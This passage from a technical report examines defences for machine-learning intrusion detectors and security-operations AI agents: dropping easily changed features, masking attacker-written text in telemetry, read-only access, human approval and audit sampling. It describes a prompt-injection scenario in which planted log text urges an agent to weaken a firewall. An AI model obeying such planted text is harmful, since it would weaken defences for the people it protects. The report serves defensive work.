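Detectors trained only on the zero-score features did almost as well as before. A neural network's F1 score on UNSW-NB15 fell from 0.956 to 0.954. On a different dataset, the researchers tried the blind padding attack by Apruzzese and colleagues, which changes real packets. The attack had succeeded up to 39.4% of the time against an SVM and 38.4% against a CNN, but it always failed when the detectors ignored the features that were easy to change.

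That zero is close to guaranteed, because padding cannot change a detector's output if the detector uses no features that padding affects. A harder test would be to change the attack command, as Verkerken and colleagues did by altering one character. A new command can also change the server's replies, which may be scored as beyond the attacker's control. Some of the zero-score features describe the traffic's destination, which may identify attacks much better in a public dataset than on a working network.

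For a system already in use, the quickest version replaces the risky features with fixed values, without retraining the model, but this can make detection much worse. On the dataset with the padding attack, the SVM's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.44, and it missed 69% of undisguised malicious flows. Its attack success rate was still 0%, because that measure counts only flows that the detector classified correctly before the attack. Further adjustments raised the F1 score for malicious traffic to 0.82. Retraining without the risky features avoided the problem, so a team that has kept its training data has a much better option.

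### Masking outsiders' text before an agent reads it

None of this protects a language model from text planted in logs. Pandey and Bhujang found that defences that leave the text in place only make the attack less likely to work, and Karanjai and colleagues found the same. AIOpsShield, a two-phase tool from Pasquini and colleagues, removes the text instead.

Before the agent goes into service, the tool finds out where outsiders' text can end up:

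1. Software lists the public entry points of the team's own application, and staff add any it has missed.
2. The software sends requests containing a harmless marker, including requests that cause errors.
3. It collects the logs, metrics and traces, and picks out every record that contains the marker.
4. For each type of record, it builds a template that separates the fields outsiders can write from the rest. A language model drafts the templates for loosely formatted logs, and the researchers advise people to check them.

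When the agent later requests telemetry, the tool compares each record with the templates and replaces any text written by outsiders with a neutral label, such as "User 12". The stored logs do not change, so human analysts can still read the original text.

The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks on agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none succeeded. However, the defence found the exposed fields with the same software the attack used to reach them, so an attacker who caused errors in a different way might find a field that the setup missed.

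Even small gaps in coverage add up. If each of the 228 record types had an independent 1% chance of being missed, the chance of at least one gap would be

1 − 0.99²²⁸ ≈ 0.90

A gap does not guarantee a successful attack, since the agent still has to read that record and treat it as true. But the team will have to look for gaps again whenever a new version of the application changes what it logs.

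### When the masked text is the evidence

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether masking made an agent worse at its job. Without an attacker, an agent running GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 runs with the original telemetry and 17 of 36 with it masked. The test is too small to rule out a loss of 20 percentage points or more. It also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrong port setting and a missing database user, neither of which depends on what a visitor typed.

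In a security operations center (SOC), what the visitor typed is often the evidence, so masking it does the least harm when the question is about counts, timing or whether a login succeeded. Masking works poorly for judging a phishing email or a suspicious file name.

Conventional software can inspect the raw text first and pass the agent only a few fixed facts, such as the text's length and which detection rules it matched. The agent would receive "matched the rule for database commands" instead of the command itself, which limits what an attacker can communicate to it. To measure how the missing detail affects the agent's verdicts, a team could replay old cases in both forms and compare its verdicts with those of analysts who read the full text. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a SOC agent.

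### Limits outside the model

A team can also limit the damage a misled agent can do.

An investigating agent can be given a read-only account that lets it search records but not change anything. Adding this limit after the system is built may take only a new account, unless the product's main selling point is automatic repair. The limit also has to cover every agent that acts on the investigating agent's report.

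**Separate approval of changes.** The agent files a request, and other software makes the change only after a human reviewer approves it. The reviewer needs to see the original records, with outsiders' text marked, because text planted to mislead the agent can also distort the agent's summary.

**Treating a refusal as an unanswered case.** If the model refuses, crashes or returns something unreadable, the alert goes to an analyst. Only an explicit verdict can close it. The extra work is small in normal use. If the agent failed to answer 2% of the example network's 1,099 daily alerts, analysts would get 22 more cases a day, which would take just under two hours at five minutes each.

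An attacker could exploit the refusal rule by sending hundreds of requests designed to cause refusals. Five hundred separate alerts would take about 42 hours to review. Grouping alerts by source and type would reduce the load, though an attacker with many addresses could partly evade the grouping. A flood of refusals is still easier to notice than a wrongly closed alert, which isn't visible.

These limits do little about a wrong verdict, because a triage agent needs permission to close alerts. Analysts can recheck a random sample of the closed ones. If they recheck a share s, the chance of finding at least one of n wrongly closed alerts is

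1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Rechecking 5% of 1,000 closed alerts would take about four hours a day. It would have a 5% chance of finding a single wrongly closed alert, and about a 50% chance of finding at least one if there were 14. Sampling is therefore better at exposing an attacker who keeps using the same trick than one who needs it to work only once.

### One blocked request, two designs

Suppose a stranger sends a web request containing a database command, along with text for any agent that reads the log. In the text, the stranger claims that a faulty setting is blocking real customers and recommends a change that would weaken the firewall. The firewall blocks and logs the request, which raises an alert.

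| Stage | Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | The agent reads the stranger's full text | The agent reads a neutral label and three facts: the firewall blocked the request, a rule for database commands matched, and the same address sent 40 similar requests |
| Investigating | The agent's account can search records and change settings | The agent's account can only search |
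| Changing a setting | The agent makes the change itself | The agent can only file a request, and a person checks it against the original record |
| No answer from the model | The alert closes | The alert goes to an analyst |

The design without limits resembles the Cloudflare set-up in Tenet's demonstration. With the limits, an attack would succeed only if the masking missed a field, the text misled the agent and the reviewer approved a bad change.

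The agent could still close the alert too early. The firewall stopped this request, but one of the other 40 might have got through, so the agent should have to check those before it closes the alert. An empty search result should not count as proof that they failed.

### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 reference work by Vassilev and colleagues covers learned detectors in the most depth. It lists three main defences that have withstood evasion attacks: adversarial training, formal verification, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's answers to many slightly altered copies of an input. All three reduce accuracy or require a lot of computation. For text planted to manipulate AI agents, NIST suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed and, for example, give separate models different permissions.

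OWASP focuses on applications built around language models. In its 2025 list of the ten main risks, it recommends minimal permissions, human approval for high-risk actions and clear labels on outside content. In its 2026 list for agents, it treats poisoned memory as a separate risk and advises developers not to give an agent more autonomy than its task requires.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, covers both machine-learning models and agents. Its countermeasures include model hardening, human approval, records of where training data came from, and limits on the tools an agent can use after reading untrusted data. MITRE updates the catalogue regularly but does not rank the countermeasures by importance.

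National cyber agencies put more weight on early design. In the 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the US agency CISA and partners in other countries advised teams to model threats before they build. In 2025, US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies recommended tracking the origin of AI data and using digital signatures to reveal tampering. David C goes furthest on prompt injection in an article for the UK centre, advising that a language model may be the wrong tool for the task if a team cannot accept the remaining risk.

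The documents mostly agree on permissions and approval. None of them estimates the cost of its measures or explains when a team can safely postpone them.

### Measures that cannot wait

| Measure | Can a team add it later? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | Labelled training data and realistic attack examples |
| Regular retraining | Yes | Checks on new data, so that retraining does not let in poison |
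| Dropping features that are easy to change | Yes, with retraining | Enough useful features left over |
| Read-only access, approval and the refusal rule | Usually | An agent whose tools and verdicts pass through software the team controls |
| Masking outsiders' text | Yes, for logs with a regular format | A fresh search for exposed fields after each software change |
| Separating the agent that reads from the one that acts | Yes, but possibly only by rebuilding | Clear boundaries between the agents |
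| Recording where data came from | Only for new data | A source label on each record when it arrives |
| Keeping raw traffic for future features | Only for new traffic | Storage, and rules on private data |

Retraining is the easiest protection to add to a detector after it is built, though elShehaby and Matrawy showed only that it weakens attacks built on the gradients of the model before retraining. A team could also switch to a learning method that resists extreme values, as ANTIDOTE did for one kind of detector.

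Source labels matter most for poisoning. If a team discovers that one source supplied bad data, it can remove that source's records and retrain, but only if it knows which records they are. Suppose the team starts labelling sources after the system has run for T days, and the detector learns from all past data. If the amount of data per day is constant, the labelled share after another t days is

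t / (T + t)

If a team starts labeling data by source after collecting it for two years without labels, half the data would still be unlabeled two years later. A detector that keeps only the last 180 days of data would have full labels after 180 days. Until then, its operators could not trace poisoned data from before the labeling began. Likewise, if the notes in an agent's memory do not record which case or log entry they came from, the team may have to delete all of them to be sure of removing one false note.

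### The missing cost figures

Researchers usually measure training time, speed and accuracy on a public dataset, because these are easy to measure in a laboratory. Pasquini and colleagues say AIOpsShield takes minimal manual effort but don't report how many hours it takes to check 228 templates or keep them up to date. There are also few figures on how long a person needs to review an agent's proposed change properly, or how much of the time saved by the agent remains afterwards.

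A rough rule shows which figures a team needs. Let E be the cost of building in a protection now and L the cost of adding it later. Let p be the chance that the team will ever need it, and H the expected harm from attacks in the meantime. Waiting is cheaper if

pL + H < E

If building the protection now takes 20 days of staff time, adding it later takes 60, and the chance of needing it is 25%, then waiting takes an expected 15 days. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the expected harm from the delay is equivalent to less than 5 days of staff time. Source labels may be impossible to add later, because information that nobody recorded can't be recovered.

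E and L are the easiest to measure. A company that runs several similar systems could add the same protection to one during development and to another a year after launch, and record the staff hours, false alarms and downtime for each. Even one such comparison would be useful, because designers currently have to guess how much these increase if they wait.
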